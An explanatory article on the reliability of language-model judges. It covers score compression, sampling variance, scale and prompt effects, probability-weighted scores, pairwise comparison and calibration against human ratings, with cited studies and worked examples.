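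The judges also seemed to compress the scale. They gave the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. But some of this difference would appear even with an unbiased judge. An essay can be in the top fifth partly because its human marker was generous, and a second marker would then tend to score it lower.

Sunkavalli checked for this using English essays that two trained people had marked. He grouped the essays by the first person's mark and compared the judges' scores with the second person's marks. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. A judge may therefore compress its scores on one kind of essay and exaggerate differences on another.

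### Why the same answer gets different scores

To score an answer, the judge model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, number or part of a word), and the program draws one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for a 7, 0.6 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 9. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). The answer being judged then gets an 8 in 60% of runs at T = 1, in 69% at T = 0.7, and in every run at T = 0.

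If the judge writes feedback before the score, the randomness starts with the feedback. One run may begin with a compliment and another with a criticism, and the probabilities for the final score depend on what the judge has already written.

Sunkavalli compared repeated scores at temperatures of 0.7 and 0 and found that sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance, depending on the judge. One judge gave the same scores on every run at temperature 0.

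*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changed when the same evaluation was repeated. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining changes to the provider's servers, where tiny rounding differences can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. These differences would be enough to change the outcome when two scores have nearly equal probabilities.

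How much scores change between runs also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) repeated its marking at temperature 0. Marks for structured questions were nearly always identical between runs, but overall marks for essays were not. The essay marks also had little correlation with human marks, between −0.07 and 0.26 on every run.

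Averaging repeated scores can preserve a ranking even when individual scores vary randomly. In a small test with 30 answers, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but their average correlated with the intended ranking at about 0.88 at every temperature. However, the ranking was easy because the answers came from three widely separated levels.

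Turning off the randomness also has drawbacks. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges agreed poorly with themselves across runs, but that forcing them to give the same rating every time lowered their agreement with people. At temperature 0, a judge with probabilities of 0.51 for a 7 and 0.49 for an 8 always gives a 7, so the score doesn't show how close the decision was.

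Newer models can be much steadier, at least on simple decisions. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had GPT-5.4, two smaller versions of it and Gemini 3 Flash decide whether 900 students' explanations of maths problems met specific criteria. At temperature 1, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.886 and 0.969 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings. These were yes-or-no decisions, so the steadiness isn't due only to the models being newer. The smallest model agreed better with people at temperature 1 than at 0 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.750 against 0.564), while GPT-5.4 did about equally well at both.

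Frohn also took a majority vote over up to seven calls, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Repeating a call reduces only the errors that differ between calls. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the total variance in scores, and differences in the judges' average harshness made up 16.7%.

A provider's update can therefore change scores more than rerunning the same model would. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average mark for the same Portuguese essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched judges between two terms could mistake such a drop for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

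### Is 1 to 10 the wrong scale?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language-model judges scored the same 150 items on all three. The items came from six test sets, with tasks ranging from deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing to rating the quality of a summary. Raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tests the effect of the scale's range, not the number of steps on it.

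Its main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than disagreement between raters. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another. The lenient judge from the five-answer table has an ICC of only 0.25.

| Scale | ICC, judges' average with people's average | Average gap, as a share of the scale | ICC among people | ICC among judges |
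|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Overall, the judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. The 0–10 scale came last on five of the six test sets. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions, where 0–10 did best with an ICC of 0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. This exception makes it harder to draw a general rule, because many developers want a judge to rate chatbot answers. But with 25 items from each test set, chance could easily have produced these differences.

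The human raters may explain part of the weak result on 0–10. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while the six women's agreement hardly changed. From 0–5 to 0–10, the judges' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, but with the women by only 0.026. A few men who used the 0–10 scale in an unusual way could account for much of the difference.

The judges were also older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran without step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers repeated the test with two judges at lower temperatures, the 0–5 scale stayed ahead in most cases.

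Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 17 judges, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They varied only the range of allowed scores and converted the results to a common 0–100 scale. Their main judge, GPT-5-mini, scored its own answers. On Arena-Hard, its average score was 97.4 with the 0–5 range and 93.3 with the 0–10 range. On a test of following explicit instructions, the scores of one in five answers changed by more than 10 points between those two ranges.

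Kim and colleagues' results show that a judge favours certain numbers. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 5 in 78.9% of cases, though many of the tasks were maths and science questions that it had probably answered correctly, so full marks were often right. When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which is equivalent to only 80 out of 100. It gave that score 58.5% of the time. The study collected no human scores, so it can't show which scale is more accurate.

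Stronger judges' scores shifted less on unusual ranges, such as 6.2 to 7.2, which few developers would use. When Kim and colleagues compared a 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48 on science and maths questions, the converted score moved by more than 10 points on 99.1% of answers with Llama 3.1 8B, 12.7% with GPT-5.4 and 5.3% with Qwen3.7-Plus. Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to correct or excellent answers also helped. For the 6.2–7.2 range, this instruction cut the share of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, where it is harder to decide whether an answer is excellent.

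The evidence weakly supports using a 0–5 scale with fractions, and much more strongly supports using the same scale for both measurements in a comparison.

### Small changes to the prompt

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score four sets of answers at temperature 0. They kept the answers fixed and changed the prompt in three ways. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the score numbers with letters or Roman numerals, and added reference answers with different scores attached.

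Changing the order or the labels usually made little difference for the larger models. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.553 in the usual order and 0.575 in reverse. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was less robust. On one set of 320 answers, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.664 to 0.550 when the list was in descending order, and to 0.514 when it was in random order. No format was best for every judge. Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o but mostly hurt the Qwen judges.

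The reference answer had a larger effect. When the prompt included a reference with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. Agreement with people was generally highest when the reference had full marks. DeepSeek-V3 also gave fewer 5s with a full-mark reference than with no reference, when it gave a 5 to more than half the FLASK answers. The researchers wrote worse references for the lower scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text.

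A developer can also ask for harsher marking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate four models' explanations of 400 sentiment labels on nine criteria, each with five levels. The first prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, but scores were still high, and relevance averaged 5.00 for all four models. Overton then added three lines, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator."

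The models' overall averages fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points and the scores spread out, though relevance scores barely changed. The judge's coherence rating for GPT-OSS's own explanations changed most, falling from 4.86 to 3.63. That drop alone took GPT-OSS from second place to last, though the four averages had started within 0.03 points of one another. Asking a judge to be harsh can therefore change the order of systems as well as their scores. Overton had no human ratings, so the harsh scores may be no more accurate than the lenient ones.

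Other changes to the prompt's wording mainly affect how high the scores are overall. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* scored the same maths solutions with different prompt templates, averaging the scores from 64 calls per solution for the GPT-OSS judges. The scores shifted, but the rankings from different templates correlated above 0.9.

### What causes the bunching?

The 12-judge study suggests that judges are generous because most answers look strong when judged alone. The experiment with full-mark references supports this, since DeepSeek-V3 gave fewer top scores once it had an excellent answer to compare with. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a more striking result by Shibata and Miyamura. When Llama 3.1 8B marked English learners' essays, comparing them in pairs gave a weighted kappa of 0.633 with human marks,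 against 0.021 for scoring them one at a time. (Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.) But turning comparisons into marks also requires someone to set their overall level, which may account for part of the gain.

A missing comparison can't be the whole explanation, because without one the GPT-OSS judges spread their scores widely and Sunkavalli's judges were too harsh.

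Whole-number scores explain many of the ties. Suppose a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, average 7.8 for one answer and 8.2 for another, and 8 is the most likely score for both. At temperature 0, the judge gives both an 8. The 12-judge study tested this explanation by using the weighted average as the score, a method which the next section covers. Rounding can't explain why scores are high, because it moves them down as often as up.

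Judges may have learned to favor certain scores from ratings in their training data, such as product reviews and school marks. A model trained on far more scores of 7.0 than of 7.2 might keep giving 7.0 on a scale that ends at 7.2, as GPT-5-mini did. DeepSeek-V3's tendency to give 5 and GPT-4o's to give 4 would also fit this explanation. But none of these studies tested it by changing the ratings in a model's training data. Kim and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and Li, Dou and colleagues propose examining training data as future work.

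Alignment training, which teaches a chatbot to be helpful and polite, might make it score answers too generously. None of these studies tested this by having the same model score the same answers before and after that training. The essay results are evidence against a simple version of the idea. Sunkavalli's judges were commercial and open chat models, which normally go through such training, and all but one scored the Portuguese essays more harshly than people did.

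Vague criteria are a better-supported explanation, at least for the instability. Kim and colleagues found that changing the score range moved 19.9% of GPT-5-mini's scores by more than 10 points on tasks that called for judgement, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. In the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, agreement among judges on the 0–5 scale (measured by ICC) was 0.969 for comparing the meaning of sentences but only 0.632 for chatbot answers.

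People's ICC for the same chatbot answers was 0.899, but that figure is for the average of 12 people, and the judges' figure is for the average of six models. Averaging evens out individual disagreements, so a larger panel looks more reliable. The standard correction for panel size puts a single person at about 0.43 and a single judge at about 0.22. The 0.899 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the criteria were clear to people, and one person's score for a chatbot answer is also an unreliable standard, though still better than one judge's.

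Some of that disagreement may be over items that have more than one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* and show that the way researchers collect and combine human ratings can change which judge looks best, and even what people conclude about the system the judge scores.

For example, readers might think that a lighthouse story with beautiful sentences and a weak ending could fairly get a 6 or an 8, but the form allows only one number. If most of them write down a 6, a judge that gives the story an 8 will look nearly two points too generous, even though all of them would have accepted an 8.

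## How can a better score be drawn from the same judge without human labels?

A developer can use more of what the judge computes, or ask it more questions. Both approaches can break ties and reduce random variation, and some methods also help the judge put answers in the right order. Neither approach can show whether an 8 should have been a 5, because that requires human scores.

### Averaging the possible scores

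The probability-weighted score is the average of all the possible scores, each weighted by the probability that the judge gives it:

S = Σ i · p(i),

where p(i) is the probability of score i. Suppose 8 is the likeliest score for two lighthouse stories. For one story, the probabilities of a 7, 8 and 9 are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, so S = 8.00. For the other they are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, so S = 8.35. The program can now rank the second story higher without another call to the judge.

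*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the judge's single most likely verdict, using four judges and two sets of answer pairs with known preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time, from 1 to 9 and without writing an explanation, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%, with ties counted as half right.

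Most of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and the average score picked the better answer in 72% of those. Random guessing would pick it in 50%, so breaking ties this way adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points. Using a finer scale instead of averaging did not reduce ties. With 99 possible scores rather than nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs.

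Breaking ties also produces some wrong choices. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score two attempts by an AI agent to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct. They repeated the evaluation 100 times. On a 1–5 scale, the most likely scores favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The weighted average of the same five scores favoured the correct attempt 69 times and the faulty one 31 times. Tossing a coin for each tie would have given about 56 correct choices, so the average gained about 13 over chance tie-breaking. With 20 levels instead of five, the average favoured the correct attempt 77 times.

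*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the 12-judge study from the previous section, also tested weighted scores. For each judge, the next table shows the average share of pairs ordered correctly across ten test sets and the average Pearson correlation with graded ratings across seven. The reference judgements came partly from people and partly from GPT-4. The program broke ties between written scores at random.

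| Judge | Pairs correct, written score | Pairs correct, weighted score | Correlation, written score | Correlation, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For Selene, Llama and Phi-4, weighting improved the choice between two answers but barely changed the correlation. We would expect this if weighting mainly separates answers that had the same whole-number score.

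The study attributes Qwen's poor results to badly calibrated probabilities. The way the model splits numbers into tokens could also contribute. Qwen models treat each digit as a separate token, so a 10 starts with the same token as a 1, and a program that reads only the first token would count the top score as the lowest. Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem by using letters for the levels of their scale.

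The judge must also follow an instruction to answer with only a score. Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained to write feedback first, did not do so in the 12-judge study, and its weighted scores were useless. Wang and colleagues used a different prompt with the same model, and its weighted scores beat its most likely scores by nine points on RewardBench.

The calculation takes almost no compute, but many providers don't expose token probabilities. Without them, a developer can estimate S by running the judge repeatedly at temperature 1 and averaging the scores. For the two stories above, the true difference is 0.35 points. With 20 runs per story, the estimated difference would typically be off by about 0.19, so 40 calls would usually rank the stories in the same order as two calls with token probabilities.

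### What happens when the judge reasons first

Wang and colleagues also found that having the judge write an explanation before the score narrows its score distribution. On their 1–9 scale, the standard deviation for GPT-4o averaged 0.82 points without an explanation and 0.31 with one. The distribution depends on the explanation the judge happens to write, so a single run leaves out the scores that other explanations would have led to.

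The weighted average helps less when the judge writes an explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, it added 7.1 points of accuracy on RewardBench without an explanation but only 3.1 points with one. Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama's weighted scores from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

This conflicts with common advice. For example, the Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends having the judge write its rationale before its label, because this can make the label much more accurate. Both can be right, since the guide's judge returns a label and discards the probabilities. Smaller models in Wang and colleagues' tests also needed the explanation when choosing between two answers. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. However, the models tested were older, and the results may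 not hold for current ones that reason at length by default. To use both the reasoning and the probabilities, a developer can sample several explanations and average the probability-weighted scores that follow them.

### The probability of "yes"

The developer can instead ask the judge, "Is this a good answer to the request?" and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This also takes one call and needs token probabilities.

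In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, this method ordered 74–78% of pairs correctly for the four judges in the table above. It helped Qwen3 14B most, raising its accuracy from 74% with written scores to 78%. But for all four judges, the method's scores correlated less well with graded ratings than written scores did, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.53.

This is because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A judge may give a decent story a 0.97 probability of being good and a superb one 0.995. The order is right, but the gap is tiny compared with the difference in quality. Converting each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), would stretch the top of the scale, giving 3.5 and 5.3. The conversion never changes the order, and it can't separate two answers whose probabilities have both rounded to 1.

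Kwok and colleagues found this saturation when they scored videos of robots at successive stages of a task. A method based on the probability of "true" often reached 1.0 almost immediately, even when the robot later failed. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the order of the stages, compared with 0.966 for weighted scores on a 20-level scale, averaged over five runs.

### Reading the judge's activations

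While a judge processes an answer, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the answer's quality from these numbers. To build one, the developer runs the judge on many answers, records the activations at the point where the score would come next, and fits a set of weights that separates good answers from bad ones. The judge doesn't change. To score a new answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

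Probes need labelled examples, but the labels don't have to come from people. The 12-judge study trained one set of probes on GPT-4's preferences and another on answers from two stronger models, labelled good, and two weaker models, labelled bad. Averaged over the ten test sets, the choice of labels made a difference of at most one percentage point. However, a probe trained on GPT-4's preferences may copy GPT-4's mistakes, and one trained on answers from strong and weak models could learn to recognise a model's style instead of quality.

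With GPT-4's labels, probes ordered 73% of pairs correctly for Prometheus, 78% for Qwen3 14B and 80% for Phi-4. Prometheus's written scores ordered 66% correctly, so the probe recovered information missing from those scores. For Phi-4, the probe did no better than the much simpler weighted score.

The results also varied widely between test sets. Qwen's probe raised accuracy from 61% to 90% on JudgeBench but lowered it from 82% to 74% on RewardBench. The Qwen and Phi-4 probes correlated less well with graded ratings than those judges' written scores did, perhaps because the training objective pushes predictions towards the extremes. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

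### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Averaging several runs works with any judge, but it reduces only random error. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality, a fixed bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging K runs reduces the standard deviation of the error to σ/√K and leaves b unchanged. If σ is 0.8 and the judge adds a point to long answers, averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, but long answers still get the extra point.

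Kwok and colleagues measured the effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks whose outcomes a program can check. The judge's written scores tied on 26.7% of pairs with one run and on 5.5% when 16 runs were averaged. A single weighted score was still about as accurate as the average of 16 written ones. Averaging 16 weighted scores raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, but the later runs added little because the judge kept making the same mistakes on hard cases.

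Some of those mistakes come from the prompt. A phrase such as "demanding reader" might lower the score of a funny story more than that of a sad one. Averaging ten runs of the same prompt keeps this error, but averaging over ten different wordings may partly cancel it. Suppose the error from the wording has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the error from each run has one of 0.6. The average then has an error of about 0.44 with ten runs of one prompt, and about 0.23 with one run each of ten prompts.

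*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested whether averaging over equivalent prompts improves a judge's scores. The judges rated the research quality of 2,780 health and life-science articles from 1 to 4, seeing only titles and abstracts. One researcher had scored the same articles. With Gemma 3 27B, averaging ten runs spread over equivalent prompts, rather than ten runs of one prompt, raised the correlation with the researcher's scores in 15 of 16 groups of prompts, usually by 0.01 to 0.05.

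For five other models, averaging the scores from all 58 prompts gave a higher correlation than any single prompt. With Qwen3 32B, the mean correlation for a single prompt was 0.281 and the best was 0.326, while the averaged scores reached 0.433. Each prompt ran only once on these models, so much of the gain may come from having 58 scores instead of one. Averaging also protects against an unlucky choice of wording. With Llama 4 Scout, one prompt had a correlation of 0.027, compared with 0.446 for the average of all 58.

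With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, written scores had an average correlation of 0.400 on single prompts, and probability-weighted scores had an average of 0.486. Averaging over all the prompts raised both to 0.523. Averaging and weighting seem to recover much of the same information, but weighting needs far fewer calls.

Running the judge again or rewording the prompt does not remove a bias that appears under every prompt. Using different judge models can cancel some of the biases that only one of them has.

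### Separate criteria and described scores

When a developer asks only for an overall score, the judge has to decide what matters. For the lighthouse story, the developer could instead ask for separate scores for plot, prose and the portrayal of fear, then average them. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a forum post, suggests having the model devise a dozen or two criteria, keeping them fixed, and scoring each from 1 to 10, ideally with a separate call for each. It argues that even fairly arbitrary criteria make the average steadier, but that the average's accuracy depends on choosing good criteria.

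Averaging three scores with independent errors gives a steadier result than using one score, even if all three criteria are irrelevant. An equal average also assumes that every criterion matters equally, so a dull story with perfect punctuation could score too high.

On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether an attempt met the specification, produced the right output and avoided errors. The scores from each question alone ordered 75.2–76.4% of pairs correctly, and the average of the three ordered 78.3%. Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) found the opposite on other tasks. Their paper, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared a single set of instructions describing every score on the scale with versions that split the judgement into parts. The table shows some of the results, with average error against expert scores given as a share of the scale.

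| Task | Judge | One overall score | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| School essays | GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Detecting harmful replies | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| Biology answers | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Biology answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

For the essays and harmful replies, a model split the criteria into smaller ones, and the program tuned their weights on artificial examples. For the biology answers, the judge checked each item on an expert's list with a separate yes-or-no question. Separate questions helped Claude 3.5 Haiku considerably and two other small models slightly, perhaps because small models handle many requirements at once poorly. Most of the differences on these answers were within the margin of error.

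The two studies also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues measured how often the better attempt scored higher, while Dev and colleagues measured how close each score came to the experts'. Splitting could therefore rank attempts more accurately and still move their scores further from the experts'. The essay graders also used the single set of instructions, so a judge given the same instructions had an advantage.

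Describing each score, as those instructions did, is a separate technique from splitting. The lighthouse prompt at the start described only a 1 and a 10. A developer could add that a 4 has a plot that makes sense but the fear changes nothing, a 6 makes the fear matter but resolves it too easily, and an 8 would keep a demanding reader reading to the end. These descriptions, or anchors, give the judge a basis for choosing one score over an adjacent one and add little text to the prompt.

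The direct evidence for anchors is limited. In the range experiment by Kim and colleagues, telling the judge when to give full marks made scores on maths problems much more stable, but it helped far less on open-ended questions. Dev and colleagues gave every method a version of the described scale, so they didn't test what happens without it. They did test instructions that a model had rewritten to be longer, with more detailed rules. With these, GPT-4.1's error on essays barely changed, but its error on harmful replies rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. A developer should therefore check that a more detailed rubric helps.

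### Turning comparisons into a scale

A judge that can't give consistent numbers may still be able to say which of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such verdicts into a scale. It gives each answer i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two equally strong answers each win half the time. A difference in strength of 0.69 gives the stronger answer odds of 2 to 1, and a difference of 1.39 gives it odds of 4 to 1.

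Suppose a judge compares three stories, A, B and C, 15 times per pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. The odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which fit the model exactly. Setting C's strength to 0 puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.39.

Real verdicts rarely fit the model this exactly. If A had beaten C only nine times, the strengths that make the results most likely would be about 0.73 for A, 0.37 for B and 0 for C. The model would then predict that A beats B 59% of the time, compared with the observed 67%, and that A beats C 68% of the time, compared with the observed 60%. The fitted strengths match each story's total number of wins and spread the error across the pairs. If one story wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so programs usually add a small penalty for extreme values.

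The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of calls it needs. N answers make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a careful developer shows the judge each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Twenty answers therefore need 380 calls, even if the judge sees each ordering only once.

Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons when the aim is only to find the best answer. They arrange the N candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once first and once second. They then compare every candidate with the k leaders, called "pivots". This takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 for 20 candidates and three pivots, against 190 for comparing every pair once. Combined with weighted scores, repeated runs and separate criteria, the method raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts.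 A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, comparing two answers worked better than scoring them singly for some judges but not others. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when choosing between two answers and 88.0% with weighted scores for single answers. The smaller models often did better with single answers, which gave them less text to handle at once.

### Pass/fail or a graded scale?

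Some practitioners advise against graded scores. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle values to avoid hard decisions. A pass/fail question forces them to decide and is faster to answer. Chrome for Developers also recommends pass/fail scoring for judges, because people and models tend to bunch their scores in the middle or inflate them.

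*ResearchRubrics* (2025) had judges check reports by AI research agents against a list of criteria, and found that they agreed with people more when they used two labels instead of three, the third being for partial credit. With two labels, agreement rose by about 20 percentage points, to a macro F1 of between 0.72 and 0.76. Macro F1 scores each label separately and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. But having fewer labels also makes it easier to agree by chance. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, a gap of 17 points. Most of the improvement could therefore come from removing an option rather than from more accurate judging.

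Pass/fail verdicts also create many ties. If a judge passes 80% of answers and its verdicts are independent, two answers get the same verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A developer choosing among eight drafts may find that seven pass. The standard statistical result is that pass/fail verdicts also require larger samples than graded scores to detect a difference. When scores follow a bell curve, reducing them to above or below the middle discards about 36% of the information about a change in the average, so a test needs roughly 57% more answers. AI Evals FAQ argues that graded scores require the larger samples, which can still be right if raters use the graded scale so inconsistently that its extra detail is mostly noise.

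Allowing scores between whole numbers can help one judge and hurt another. In one run of the journal-article experiment, Gemma 3 used whole numbers and gave 2,643 of 2,780 articles a 3. Allowing values in between raised its average correlation from 0.348 to 0.377, but the same change worsened GPT-4.1-mini's correlations. Judges also differ in how well their scores match people's. In the scale comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 5, with fractions allowed, had an intraclass correlation of 0.816 with the average of 12 people, compared with 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a small model.

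Several pass/fail questions can supply a graded score. AI Evals FAQ suggests replacing an accuracy rating with a count such as "4 out of 5 expected facts included", and *Ask, Don't Judge* describes a system that has a model write pass/fail questions and combines the answers into scores. This works well when a reader can list the parts that make up quality. It works less well for a story, because two stories can pass the same ten checks when only one is memorable. Pass/fail questions are better for finding faults, and a graded score or a comparison is better for choosing among answers without faults.

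### The missing link to human scores

Reducing random error can bring a judge's scores closer to people's. When Kwok and colleagues used weighted scores and eight runs with a judge that other researchers had trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. But reducing random error doesn't correct a judge that is confidently too generous. If readers would give a story a 5 and the judge puts all its probability on 8, the weighted score and the average of a hundred runs will both be 8.

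Bradley–Terry strengths are only relative. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every predicted win probability unchanged, so the strengths can't show whether the best of three stories is excellent or merely less bad than the others.

A second model trained to predict the judge's scores can't correct their overall level either. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict how GPT-5.4 would score the models' own answers. Their measure of calibration, which is based on closeness to GPT-5.4's scores, rose from 0.504 to 0.609 on one test set. If GPT-5.4 scores answers a point too high, a model that predicts its scores perfectly will too.

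*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* gives an example with four articles that deserve a 4, 3, 2 and 1. A judge scores each one five times, and its averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The order is correct, but the weakest article scores only 0.6 points below the best instead of 3. More runs would make the 2.6 more precise, but someone has to score some of the articles to find out that it should be a 1.

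## How can judge scores be corrected with a small set of human labels?

A developer can have people score a sample of the answers that the judge has already scored, then compare the two sets of scores to work out how the judge errs. The developer can then correct each score, for example by changing every 8 to a 5, or correct only the average over many answers. The average is easier to correct because the developer needs to know only the judge's average error, not its error at each point on the scale.

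### Three ways to correct each score

Suppose a judge and some readers have scored the same eight stories. The judge gave two stories a 6, two a 7, two an 8 and two a 9. The last three columns show the judge's scores after correction by each of three methods.

| Judge's score | Readers' scores for the two stories | Mean and spread matched | Isotonic regression | Quantiles matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
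| 6 | 2 and 5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 and 6 | 4.4 | 5.75 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 and 9 | 6.6 | 5.75 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 and 9 | 8.9 | 7 | 9 |

Matching the mean and spread shifts and stretches the judge's scores until they have the same average and standard deviation as the readers'. The judge's scores average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, and the readers' average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The corrected score for a judge score j is therefore

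g(j) = 5.5 + (2.5 / 1.12) × (j − 7.5).

Isotonic regression finds the never-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. It starts from the readers' average at each judge score, which is 3.5, 6, 5.5 and 7. The average drops from 6 to 5.5 as the judge score rises from 7 to 8, so it pools the four stories with those two scores and gives each one their joint average, 5.75.

Quantile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. The corrected score is g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)), where F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j and F_H is the same function for human scores. The lowest quarter of the judge's scores are 6s and the lowest quarter of the readers' scores are 2s, so a 6 becomes a 2.

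The methods differ most on stories that the judge scored 9. Readers gave the two such stories an average of 7, so isotonic regression is calibrated on this sample, while the other two methods give scores about two points too high. Their scores are also too low for the stories that the judge gave a 6. These two methods spread scores as widely as people do, but by the equation in the section on bunching, a calibrated judge with a correlation of only 0.45 with the readers should spread its scores less than half as widely.

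Restoring the spread of the readers' scores is useful for some purposes. Readers gave two of the eight stories a 9, and quantile matching also produces two 9s, although only one goes to a story that readers gave a 9. With isotonic regression, no story scores above 7, so a developer might conclude that none was excellent.

### How well the maps work

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods and found a similar trade-off in real data. Their datasets all used a five-point scale, and the raw judge scores typically differed from human scores by about 0.77 points. The last column of the table gives the change in the distance between the judge's score distribution and the human one. That distance is how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the first distribution into the second.

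| Method | Typical error after correction | Change in error | Change in distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | −31% | −28% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | −28% | −1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | −26% | +9% |

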